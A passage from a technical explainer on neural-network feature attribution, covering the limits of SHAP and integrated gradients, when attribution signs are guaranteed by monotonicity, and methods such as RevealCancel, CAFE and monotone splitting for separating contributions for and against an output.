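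A rule based only on the attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, for both models. It is therefore correct for the falling model with probability r and for the rising model with probability 1 − r. Sensitivity is then at most r and specificity at most 1 − r, which gives the limit. The attribution can also change while the behaviour near x stays the same. If the rising model's output at 0 were 2.5 instead of 0.5, its attribution would be −1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every combination of attribution and behaviour near x, there is a model that has both.

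### Tests on trained networks

These constructions might not arise in networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was between 80 and 100 per cent on every dataset except abalone, where the network predicts a number.

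They trained ten networks for each dataset and sampled 20 test examples. To find the true direction of a feature's effect, they made 20 copies of the example, with the feature's value spread evenly over 10 per cent of its range on either side of the original value. If the average output was higher for the half of the copies with larger feature values than for the other half, the correct answer was to raise the feature. They then tried to predict this answer from the attribution, using 40 different cut-offs for how positive the attribution had to be. In a second task, they tried to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

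SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Ranges from 1 to 50 per cent gave similar results. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. None of these methods did much better than chance on images. The image tests used single pixels, which may hardly affect the output, so they are weaker evidence about attributions for whole regions.

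Other experiments have found that magnitudes are easier to get right than signs. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, in a controlled setting. DeepSHAP found the relevant features when the test ignored signs, but had trouble distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a similar gap for sparse-autoencoder features in the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. The researchers compared SHAP values, averaged over many sentences, with the effect of strengthening each feature. The correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction. They had computed the SHAP values for a separate linear classifier trained on the features, and the classifier's raw weights matched the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. Averaging may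 explain the difference, because a linear classifier's SHAP values depend on how far each feature is from its average, and these deviations largely cancel over many sentences.

### How much simplicity is enough?

One objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case in a rich class of models. Any short summary will be the same for some pair of different networks, and a user may have good reasons to think their network is not unusual.

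Bilodeau and colleagues reply with models too simple for their theorem to cover, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with n at least 2. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and look at x = 1, with baseline data centred on zero and an average of $x^n$ between one half and one. For every complete and linear method, the sign of the attribution then differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. For example, when n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline data are split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline data is 0.64. The attribution is therefore −0.64, although the slope is +1.

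Fitting the training data does not determine a single model either. If two features are nearly identical, a model can predict equally well with $x_1$, $x_2$, or $2x_1 - x_2$. The second feature's coefficient in these models is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about ranking features by importance. When features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features.

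Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out what a user must already know about a model for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed output. An explanation is informative if the models that also match it are less flexible as a set, meaning less able to fit random labels. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.

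These results limit the scope of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem by showing that attributions can carry information about simple enough models. But the sign of an informative attribution may not predict the effect of a change to the input. Günther and colleagues also leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

### Very small changes

The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not a complete method. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can show whether a small enough change in a feature would noticeably move the output, while SHAP and integrated gradients may do no better than guessing on the same task. They differ because SHAP and integrated gradients use a baseline, while the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour right around the input.

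How small a change must be for the gradient's sign to predict its effect depends on the model. At a dose of 1.5, the slope of −1 correctly implies that a slightly lower dose would be better. Any reduction of less than 1 helps, but a larger one leaves the patient worse off, and the gradient doesn't show where this limit lies. Günther and colleagues give a more extreme case, a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, where the gradient at any point depends on the wiggles and carries no information about the line.

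Gradients are informative if the user knows limits on both their size and how fast they change. A limit on their size alone is not enough, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under that limit. Alternatively, a developer could guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input.

Stability of this kind can conflict with giving useful advice. Suppose a model accepts an input if x is at most 0 or at least 2, and a user can change x by at most 1. From 0.9, only a decrease leads to acceptance, and from 1.1, only an increase does. If a positive attribution means that the user should raise x, and a negative one that the user should lower it, the attribution must be negative at 0.9 and positive at 1.1. An attribution that changes gradually must pass through zero in between, where the user gets no advice about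 which way to change x.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no single attribution method can always give useful advice on how to change a model's output and also change only slightly when the input does. They give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One way around the problem is to return several attributions for the same input, so that a user with two options would learn of both.

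### Attribution as accounting

Some of these failures disappear if attributions aren't meant to predict what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues quote the inventors of integrated gradients, who described the method's purpose as "accounting the contributions of each feature". On this reading, the rising and falling models in the proof should both receive +1, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. Changing a model's output at the baseline should also change its attributions.

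This defence works, but it gives up much of what people want from a sign. Günther and colleagues studied models that add up a separate decision tree for each feature. For such a model, SHAP gives exactly each feature's contribution minus that feature's average contribution. But if the trees can have any depth, the SHAP values are still uninformative about the rest of the model. A correct account of one applicant's score may therefore reveal nothing about the score the model would give another applicant, or the same applicant with a higher income.

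Günther and colleagues respond to the accounting defence by pointing out that every practical method they consider probes the model at inputs other than the one being explained. They conclude that one should judge such a method by what it reveals about the model as a whole. This standard is reasonable for an auditor but perhaps too strict for someone who only wants to break down one number. Günther and colleagues also doubt that current methods are adequate for the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

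### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know what a change would do can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to find out whether a feature affects the output. Suppose the output never changes by more than L for each unit of the feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and looks for any change in the output. If the model ignores the feature, the output never changes, so the specificity is 1. If the feature can move the output by at least ε (epsilon), then

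$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

An output that reaches ε somewhere stays nonzero for a distance of ε/L on either side, so a change must be visible in a fraction $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of the range. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially if several features may have to change together. For ten features and the same figures, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. Some search methods need fewer runs, but it is unclear for which tasks they provably work.

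A question about one specific change takes much less computation to answer. In the drug example, one extra run at a dose of 1.6 shows that a higher dose would be worse. For exclusive-or with both features on, one run with the first feature off shows that removing it raises the output. The user has to decide in advance which feature to change, by how much, and what to do with the others. Attributions can help to choose which features to test when there are too many to test them all, but the test should determine the direction of the effect.

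## When is the sign guaranteed to mean something?

Changing one feature and rerunning the model shows which way that change moves the output, but some features move the output the same way in every run. When a feature has this monotone effect, readers can trust the sign of its attribution without further runs, and the proof is short.

### A proof for monotone effects

The inputs in which each feature lies between its baseline value and its actual value form a box, with the baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$ at opposite corners. Suppose that moving feature $i$ towards its actual value never lowers the output anywhere in this box. The other features may interact with each other in any way.

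Integrated gradients averages the feature's slope along a straight line through the box and multiplies it by $x_i - x'_i$. By assumption,

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \ge 0$$

at every point on the line, so the attribution cannot be negative. The Shapley value averages the differences $f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)$. Each difference compares two corners of the box that differ only in feature i, so none of them is negative, and neither is their average. Both arguments also work for any increasing function of the output, because it never falls where the output never falls. If moving the feature never raises the output, both attributions are negative or zero on every increasing scale.

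The removal reading also holds, because setting feature i back to its baseline value moves the input from one corner of the box to another and cannot raise the output. The weaker dominance condition for Shapley values does not guarantee this.

The proof rules out a wrong sign, but a feature that affects the output can still get an attribution of zero. For the minimum of two numbers at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients assigns zero to $x_2$, even though setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

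Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove the result for every method that follows a path from baseline to input along which no feature moves away from its input value. Integrated gradients uses the straight path. The Shapley value averages over paths that change one feature at a time, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

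Completeness alone doesn't guarantee that the sign is meaningful. Suppose the output is ab, both features are 1, and the baseline is zero. A path from the baseline to the input could switch a on, b on, a off, b off, then a on and b on again. Feature a loses 1 when it switches off while b is on, and b gains 1 each time it switches on. The attributions are −1 for a and +2 for b. They add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires, but a's attribution is negative even though raising a never lowers ab when both features are between 0 and 1.

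Lundstrom and colleagues used paths of this kind to refute a claim that the inventors of integrated gradients had based on a uniqueness theorem from the economics of cost sharing. In cost sharing, a customer who demands more never reduces the total cost, so every share is positive or zero. A neural network's output can fall when a feature increases, so the theorem carries over only with an additional axiom, which requires that no feature gets a negative attribution when the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

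### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the range between the baseline and the input. In the drug example, the benefit rises all the way from no dose to a dose of 0.9, so the plus sign is correct at that dose. But raising the dose to 1.6 would lower the benefit from 0.99 to 0.64.

If a method averages over several baselines, the condition must hold between each baseline and the input. The condition failed for the person with log-odds of 1.9, even though the feature's effect was monotone, because half the background data lay above that person's value and half below.

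Conditional Shapley values have no such guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi give the function $100x + y$ and three equally likely inputs (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attribution to y is about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). Anyone who read these values as a description of the function would think that raising y lowers the output. The values arise because x must be 1 whenever y is 0, and x = 1 adds 100 to the output. Monotonicity is also a property of the model, so even in a monotone model, a suppressor variable's minus sign is not evidence about the world.

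Even a correct sign can be misread if the feature's actual value is below its baseline. In the linear model, b = 1 has an attribution of +3 against a baseline of 2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) divides an attribution by the change in the feature to get a per-unit attribution. Here that is 3/(−1) = −3, which shows that raising b lowers the output.

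None of this fixes the size of a feature's share, which depends on the method and the scale of the output. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, and the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Integrating along other paths on which neither feature decreases can give $x_1$ anything from 125, if it moves first, to 215, if it moves last. Taking the cube root of the output leaves $x_1 + x_2$, and all these methods then give 5 and 1. Both shares are positive in every case.

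### Signs along a chain

A feature often acts on the output through other features, so it would be useful to work out the sign of a whole chain from the signs of its links. In *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, Wellman (1987) asked what a plus sign on a link must mean for this to work. That work led to qualitative probabilistic networks, diagrams in which each arrow between two variables has a sign instead of a table of probabilities.

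For events that either happen or don't, A has a positive influence on B if A makes B at least as likely in every context, meaning whatever else is true. Suppose that A influences C only through B. Wellman's proof, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, then comes down to one equation, which holds in each context:

$$P(C\mid A) - P(C\mid \bar A) = \big[P(B\mid A) - P(B\mid \bar A)\big]\,\big[P(C\mid B) - P(C\mid \bar B)\big]$$

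Suppose smoking raises the chance of high blood pressure from 30 to 50 per cent, and high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke from 2 to 6 per cent. Through this route, smoking raises the chance of a stroke by 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. Because the two effects multiply, their combined effect is negative if exactly one of them is negative, and positive if both are negative. A feature that suppresses an inhibitor therefore promotes whatever the inhibitor was holding back.

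*Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) applies the same rule to causal diagrams, where an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. An arrow from smoking to heart disease gets a plus sign if smoking never protects anyone from heart disease, whatever their cholesterol, stress or other causes of the disease. The sign of a path is the product of its arrows' signs, so a path has no fixed sign if any of its arrows lacks one. According to *Causal Diagrams*, epidemiologists can use such diagrams to work out the direction of a bias.

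When several paths connect two variables, their effects combine. Two positive paths give a positive total, but a positive and a negative path leave the total undetermined. A small network shows that the total may not even have a constant sign:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The first path is positive everywhere, and the second is negative everywhere. From x = 0 to x = 1, only the first is active, and y rises from 0 to 1. Beyond x = 1, the second path lowers y faster than the first raises it, and y falls to −1 at x = 2.

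Signs can still be useful without numbers. Wellman considers a disease with a test that carries some risk and a treatment that has side effects. Of the eight possible strategies, the signs alone rule out five, such as testing a patient and then treating them whatever the result. The remaining three are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive. Choosing among these requires numbers, because the treatment's benefit against the disease has to be weighed against its side effects.

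Another response to an undetermined sign is to narrow the question. Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs*, add signs for influences whose direction depends on the current state of the network. Similarly, a baseline closer to the input shrinks the box in which a feature's effect has to be monotone, though the attribution then covers only the change in output from that closer baseline.

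### Why average effects are not enough

The multiplication rule fails if the signs on the links describe only average effects. Suppose that M is always 1 without X. With X, M is 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, so X raises its mean from 1 to 1.2. Suppose also that Y depends only on M:

| M | Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |

Y rises whenever M rises, so both links look positive. But the effect of X on Y is negative, because X lowers the mean of Y from 10 to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 11 = 6.6.

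The mean of M hides the problem. X raises the chance that M reaches 2 from 0 to 60 per cent, but lowers the chance that it reaches at least 1 from 100 to 60 per cent. For Y, reaching 1 is worth 10 and going on to 2 is worth only 1 more. The change in the mean of Y is therefore

$$10 \times (-0.4) + 1 \times 0.6 = -3.4$$

The effect of X on M gets a plus sign only if raising X never lowers the chance that M exceeds any threshold. VanderWeele and Robins require this for every combination of M's other direct causes. Wellman proved that, given some basic requirements, such a definition is both necessary and sufficient for chaining signs. If raising X lowers the chance that M passes even one threshold, a later variable that depends mostly on whether M passes it will fall.

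A similar mistake in medicine is called the "surrogate paradox". *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This can happen when the treatment acts on the outcome by another path, when its average effect on the intermediate measure hides harm to some patients, or when the association between the intermediate measure and the outcome isn't causal.

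A researcher can make the same mistake with a neural network. If one feature raises a second feature on average over many prompts, and the second feature raises a logit on average, the first feature may still lower the logit on average. The researcher can avoid this mistake by tracing the whole chain on each prompt before averaging.

### Checking a trained network

A researcher can check for monotonicity by rerunning a network in different contexts, but there may be too many to try. For Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities with a diagram, VanderWeele and Robins cite a proof that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which no efficient general method is known.

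With a few on/off features, a researcher can try every combination. For ten features, the 1,024 runs give 512 comparisons for each feature, one for each setting of the other nine. If all 512 go the same way, the sign of the feature's Shapley value is certain. This condition becomes harder to meet as features are added. If each comparison independently had a 99 per cent chance of going the right way, all 512 would do so only 0.6 per cent of the time. Comparisons in a real network are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide to how strict the condition is.

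Integrated gradients allows a check that takes much less computation. The method usually computes between 20 and 300 gradients along its path, and a researcher can use these same gradients to see whether a feature's gradient changes sign there. If it never does, the attribution keeps its sign under every increasing rescaling of the output. But the check doesn't cover inputs away from the path. For $f(a,b) = a - 4ab + 2a^2$, with a baseline of zero and both features at 1, the gradient with respect to a is +1 all along the path. Yet setting a to 0 raises the output from −1 to 0, so the plus sign is wrong on the removal reading.

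Random sampling can cover more of the box. If a feature's effect has the wrong direction in 1 per cent of contexts, 300 random comparisons have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, which is enough to disprove monotonicity. This takes 600 runs, however many features there are. A sample with no violations doesn't prove monotonicity, though. If the effect is +1 in 99.5 per cent of contexts and −1,000 in the rest, its average is negative, but 300 comparisons would miss all the exceptions about one time in five.

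*Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) studies how many queries are needed to distinguish monotone functions from those that are far from monotone, meaning that at least a fraction ε of their values would have to change to make them monotone. The earlier general bound is about $\sqrt{n/\varepsilon}$ queries for n possible inputs. For thirty on/off features and an ε of 1 per cent, that is about 330,000 model runs instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors. The paper improves this bound for some orderings of the inputs. It also proves that other orderings require at least about $\sqrt{n}$ queries if the test must never reject a monotone function. Those orderings are specially constructed, so tests for on/off features may need fewer queries.

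Formal verification can prove that a feature's effect keeps the same sign over a whole range of inputs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains a network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction at randomly sampled inputs, then tries to prove that no such slope exists anywhere. If the proof fails, the method increases the penalty and trains again. The main drawback is the time verification takes. Because training continues until a network passes, the procedure does not show how often ordinary networks would pass.

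Some architectures are monotone by design. If every weight is positive or zero and every activation function is increasing, as ReLU is, every path through the network is positive. In an ordinary ReLU network, a researcher can check whether all paths from a feature to the output have the same sign by multiplying the signs of the weights along each path, without running the network. But the check rarely succeeds when the weights have mixed signs. With one hidden layer of ten neurons and randomly chosen signs, all ten paths from a feature to the output agree in only 1 network out of 512. The effect may still be monotone when the paths disagree, because the paths of one sign may always outweigh the others.

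*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) argues that architectures that enforce monotonicity severely restrict what a network can learn, and that training penalties don't guarantee monotonicity. It instead uses automated theorem provers to find where an ordinary ReLU network violates monotonicity, and corrects the predictions so that they are monotone. The guarantee covers only the corrected predictions, so someone who wants to explain the original network still doesn't know whether the signs of its attributions are reliable.

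## Can contributions for and against be kept apart instead of netted?

When two features push an output in opposite directions, a single number can hide both of them. A feature's net contribution is its one summed attribution, and its gross contributions are its positive and negative parts reported separately. The difference already matters in a network with one neuron and two features:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a - b)$$

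Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, use this neuron as a toy model of heart attack risk. Feature a is chest pain, and feature b is pain that gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. The ReLU cuts the output off at zero:

| Features present | 0.9a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
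| a only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | −0.1 | 0 |

In epidemiological terms, a positive output has one sufficient cause, "a present and b absent", and b is an antagonist that blocks a. If a patient has both features and the baseline has neither, the model outputs 0 for both the patient and the baseline, so the attributions of any complete method must add up to 0.

The gradient is 0 for both features because the neuron is switched off. Integrated gradients also gives 0 for both, since the weighted sum is negative all the way from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Feature a adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, while b adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.9 if it comes second, so the attributions are +0.45 and −0.45. Intervening on the features gives a third answer, since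 removing b raises the output by 0.9 and removing a changes nothing.

### RevealCancel

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) is an early attempt to recover contributions that cancel. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network to the features. The simpler of its rules, Rescale, divides the change in a neuron's output among the inputs according to each one's share of the weighted sum. Here the output doesn't change, so both features get 0.

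Their second rule, RevealCancel, first collects a neuron's positive inputs into one group and its negative inputs into another. Here the groups are $\Delta^+ = 0.9$ and $\Delta^- = -1$. It then averages the effect of each group with and without the other. Writing r for the ReLU, and with a baseline of zero,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[r(0.9) - r(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[r(-0.1) - r(-1)\big] = 0.45$$

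$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[r(-1) - r(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[r(-0.1) - r(0.9)\big] = -0.45$$

These are the Shapley values of the two groups. Each input gets a share of its group's value in proportion to its size. With more than two features, the result can differ from the Shapley values of the individual features. If a third feature c also has a weight of 0.9 and all three are present, the output is 0.8. RevealCancel then assigns b a value of −0.5, while its exact Shapley value is −0.63, because b removes almost as much from a or c alone as from both together.

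RevealCancel separates positive and negative contributions only within each neuron. If a feature raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, its final score is still the sum of the two effects.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the RevealCancel rule on images of handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase in order to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds towards the target digit more than erasing those chosen with the other methods they compared, including integrated gradients. They also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, partly to recognise when the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, were both present. In sequences that contained both, integrated gradients sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, while RevealCancel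 never did.

However, using RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected layer and Rescale in the earlier ones produced less noisy DNA scores. A silent neuron in an early layer may have received only noise, in which case there is no real contribution to recover.

### Hidden conflicts

Dejl and colleagues give a definition of what a method should recover. Let C and C′ be two groups of features, and write $f(x \setminus C)$ for the output when the features in C return to their baseline values. C counteracts C′ if

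$$\frac{f(x) - f(x\setminus C)}{f(x\setminus C) - f(x\setminus (C\cup C'))} < 0$$

The numerator of the ratio is the effect of C on the actual input, and the denominator is the effect of C′ when C is absent. For the neuron, with C = {b} and C′ = {a}, the ratio is −0.9/0.9 = −1. The two groups conflict if either counteracts the other, and the size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two effects in magnitude, here 0.9.

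An attribution method hides a conflict if it gives the counteracted group a total of zero or fails to give the two groups opposite signs. It underreports the conflict if the counteracted group's total is smaller than the size of the conflict. By these definitions, integrated gradients hides the conflict in the neuron, and the Shapley value underreports it by half.

Their own method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), carries separate positive and negative totals through the network. A positive weight keeps each total on its own side, and a negative weight moves it to the other. The neuron therefore receives a positive input of 0.9 from a and a negative input of 1 from b. At the ReLU, CAFE calculates that the positive input alone would have produced 0.9. The neuron's actual output is 0, so the negative total must also be 0.9. The remaining 0.1 of b's input has no positive input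 left to cancel. A backward pass then divides the totals among the features, giving +0.9 to a and −0.9 to b.

The user chooses a constant c between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the cancelled amounts to report. The scores above are for c = 1. With c = 0 both features get 0, as with the gradient, and with c = 0.5 they get +0.45 and −0.45, as with the Shapley value.

One of their examples comes from a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. They extracted a small circuit of two neurons and applied it to an 89-year-old with slightly low blood oxygen and a planned admission. One neuron lowers the predicted risk for planned admissions, but less for older patients. The other raises it for low oxygen, but old age and a planned admission can switch this neuron off, and did so here. Integrated gradients gives low oxygen a score of 0. CAFE with c = 1 gives it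 +0.42, and gives age both +0.54 and −0.27. Both scores for age make medical sense. Age is a risk in itself, but it also makes a low oxygen reading less alarming, since older people can have lower normal levels.

### How common are conflicts, and does CAFE find them?

Dejl and colleagues estimate that on average 49 per cent of the neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) take part in conflicts that gradient methods miss. The share ranged from 31 per cent in the intensive-care model to 80 per cent in a home-equity credit model. For transformers adapted to tables of data, the average was 30 per cent.

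These figures count inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which is only a proxy for conflict. A neuron is also inactive when all its inputs are negative and so don't conflict, which means the true share of neurons with conflicting inputs may be well below 49 per cent. The count also doesn't measure how much the cancelled contributions would have changed the model's output.

To test accuracy, they generated data in which each numerical feature has a partner that switches it off. They defined the correct score for a switched-off feature as its full effect, and the correct score for its partner as minus the same amount. On networks built by hand to follow this rule, with two such pairs, CAFE with c = 1 made no error, while the typical error was 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 3.31 for integrated gradients. On trained networks, the errors were 0.35, 1.59 and 3.18 respectively. This ranking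 follows largely from the definition, since the correct scores are gross amounts. If they had defined the correct score as the average over orders, the Shapley value would have been the most accurate.

The tests on real data measure how well the attributions predict changes in the output when the features change at random, which doesn't require assuming a correct score. With c = 0.5, CAFE matched or beat every method of similar speed on the perceptrons for seven datasets. The gains ranged from substantial to negligible: on the home-equity data its error for small changes was 11.89, against 13.81 for integrated gradients, and on census data it was 27.549 against 27.578. It was also more than ten times as fast, on average, as sampled Shapley values. These tests used only the combined score, the positive part minus the negative part, so they support CAFE as a way to calculate net attributions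 but don't show whether the separate parts are right.

In a smaller experiment, Dejl and colleagues kept the total positive and total negative contributions separate and used the smaller of the two as a conflict score. They trained networks on data in which two features always agreed. The score rose when they broke that agreement and fell when they instead set one of the features to zero. A high score could therefore be a sign that an input combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, though they describe this work as exploratory.

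### Splitting a network in two

Another approach rewrites the whole network as a difference of two simpler ones. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, start from an identity that holds for any two numbers p and q:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) = \max(p, q) - q$$

For the neuron, p is 0.9a and q is b, so $y = g - h$ with $g = \max(0.9a, b)$ and $h = b$. Neither g nor h decreases when a or b increases. When both features are present, g and h are both 1, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

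Applying the identity in every layer splits a deep network into two networks whose weights are all positive or zero, and whose outputs differ by exactly the original output. Each neuron becomes a pair, and each negative weight becomes a positive weight that leads to the other member of the pair. Both networks are monotone, and both are convex, meaning that their slopes never decrease along any straight line. Each network on its own therefore meets the condition under which attributions have reliable signs.

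But the signs are reliable only for g and h, not for the original output. Feature b never raises that output, and it appears in g only because the identity added b to both sides. The Shapley values for g are 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, while for h the whole value of 1 is assigned to b. Someone who reads g as the case for the output and h as the case against it would therefore wrongly conclude that b contributes 0.55 in favour.

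Splitting also makes the numbers very large, because nothing cancels in the network. Activations in late layers of the image classifier VGG16 can reach about 10¹⁸. Zimmermann and Loho keep them in range by rescaling them or by shifting both members of a pair by the same amount, which leaves their difference unchanged. For the gradients, they subtract an amount that depends on a constant α. Setting α = 0 gives the true gradient of the split network, and α = 0.5 gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient.

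They tested heatmaps based on the split on 566 photographs, partly by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object. In their main comparison on VGG16, the best split method succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time, and the best existing method 88.7 per cent. For another classifier, ResNet18, the figures were almost equal, at 97.2 and 97.1 per cent. In a separate test of different values of α, a version that uses only the gradients of the split VGG16 scored 95.6 per cent at α = 0.35. It scored 89.8 per cent at α = 0.5, but only 40.1 per cent at α = 0, below the 45.8 per cent for random heatmaps. The improvement thus comes from mixing the split with the ordinary gradient. The tests measure which parts of a photograph a heatmap highlights, and do not check whether g collects evidence for a class and h evidence against it.

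The researchers came closest to separating evidence for and against an output in networks that they trained from the start on handwritten digits, as a difference of two convex parts. The second part received the image with black and white swapped. The first part then responded to strokes that were present, and the second to strokes that were missing. The researchers could not demonstrate the same separation in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18.

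### A network that can only add risk

Epidemiologists have tried to avoid cancellation by ruling out negative contributions. Rieckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Causes of Outcome Learning*, fit a small network to health data in order to find combinations of exposures that cause disease together. It predicts risk directly, on the additive scale:

$$P(\text{ill}\mid x) = r_0 + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i - t_j\Big)$$

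Here $r_0$ is the baseline risk, and the weights $v_j$ and $w_{ij}$ and the thresholds $t_j$ are all nonnegative. After training, they use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each person's predicted risk into the baseline and one contribution per exposure. They then group people with similar contributions, so that a common combination of causes shows up as a cluster.

The lung cancer table shows how a threshold can represent synergy. With s for smoking and a now standing for asbestos, this network gives the right number of cases per 1,000 in all four groups:

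$$1 + 4a + 9s + \mathrm{ReLU}(21a + 21s - 21)$$

The last neuron stays at 0 with either exposure alone and outputs 21 with both. Dividing that output between the exposures in proportion to their weighted inputs gives each 10.5. Smoking then contributes 19.5 cases and asbestos 14.5, the same as their averages over orders of removal.

Replacing the last neuron with ReLU(21a + 40s − 40) leaves all four risks in the table unchanged, but smoking then contributes 22.8 cases and asbestos 11.2. The constraint therefore makes every contribution positive but does not determine its size.

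It also excludes some patterns. If the network's inputs record only whether an exposure is present, the network can't represent any exposure as protective. It also can't represent two exposures when either alone is enough, because each neuron responds more steeply as exposures accumulate, so the joint effect is at least as large as the sum of the separate effects.

Rieckmann and colleagues relax these limits by giving each category its own input, so that sex becomes two inputs, one for men and one for women. With a separate input $\bar b$ for the absence of b, the heart attack neuron becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a + 0.9\bar b - 0.9)$, which has only positive weights and directly represents the sufficient cause "a present and b absent". A patient with chest pain that doesn't worsen with breathing gets +0.45 from each of the two inputs. But for the patient with both features, the output is 0 and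 so is every contribution. The method can therefore find what causes the outcome, but for someone protected from the outcome, it shows neither the cause nor what blocked that cause.

### Three minus two, or 101 minus 100

There is a general objection to gross amounts. If $f = g - h$, then for any function k it is also true that

$$f = (g + k) - (h + k)$$

An output of 1 may be 3 − 2 or 101 − 100. If k is increasing, the new parts are still monotone wherever the old ones were. Completeness fixes only the difference between the two sides, so a method that reports both needs a further convention to fix their sizes. On the heart attack neuron, the conventions give different totals:

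| Method | Total for | Total against | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | All features move together |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | Every order counts equally |
| RevealCancel | 0.45 | 0.45 | A neuron's positive and negative inputs each come first half the time |
| CAFE with c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Within a neuron, a cancelled input counts as if nothing had opposed it |
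| Monotone splitting | 1 | 1 | The negative inputs are added to both sides |

For CAFE, the totals also depend on how the network is wired. The minimum of two numbers can be computed as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, both networks output 1. CAFE's rules with c = 1 give these scores:

| Network | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Totals |
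|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | +1 and −1 | +1 | 2 − 1 |
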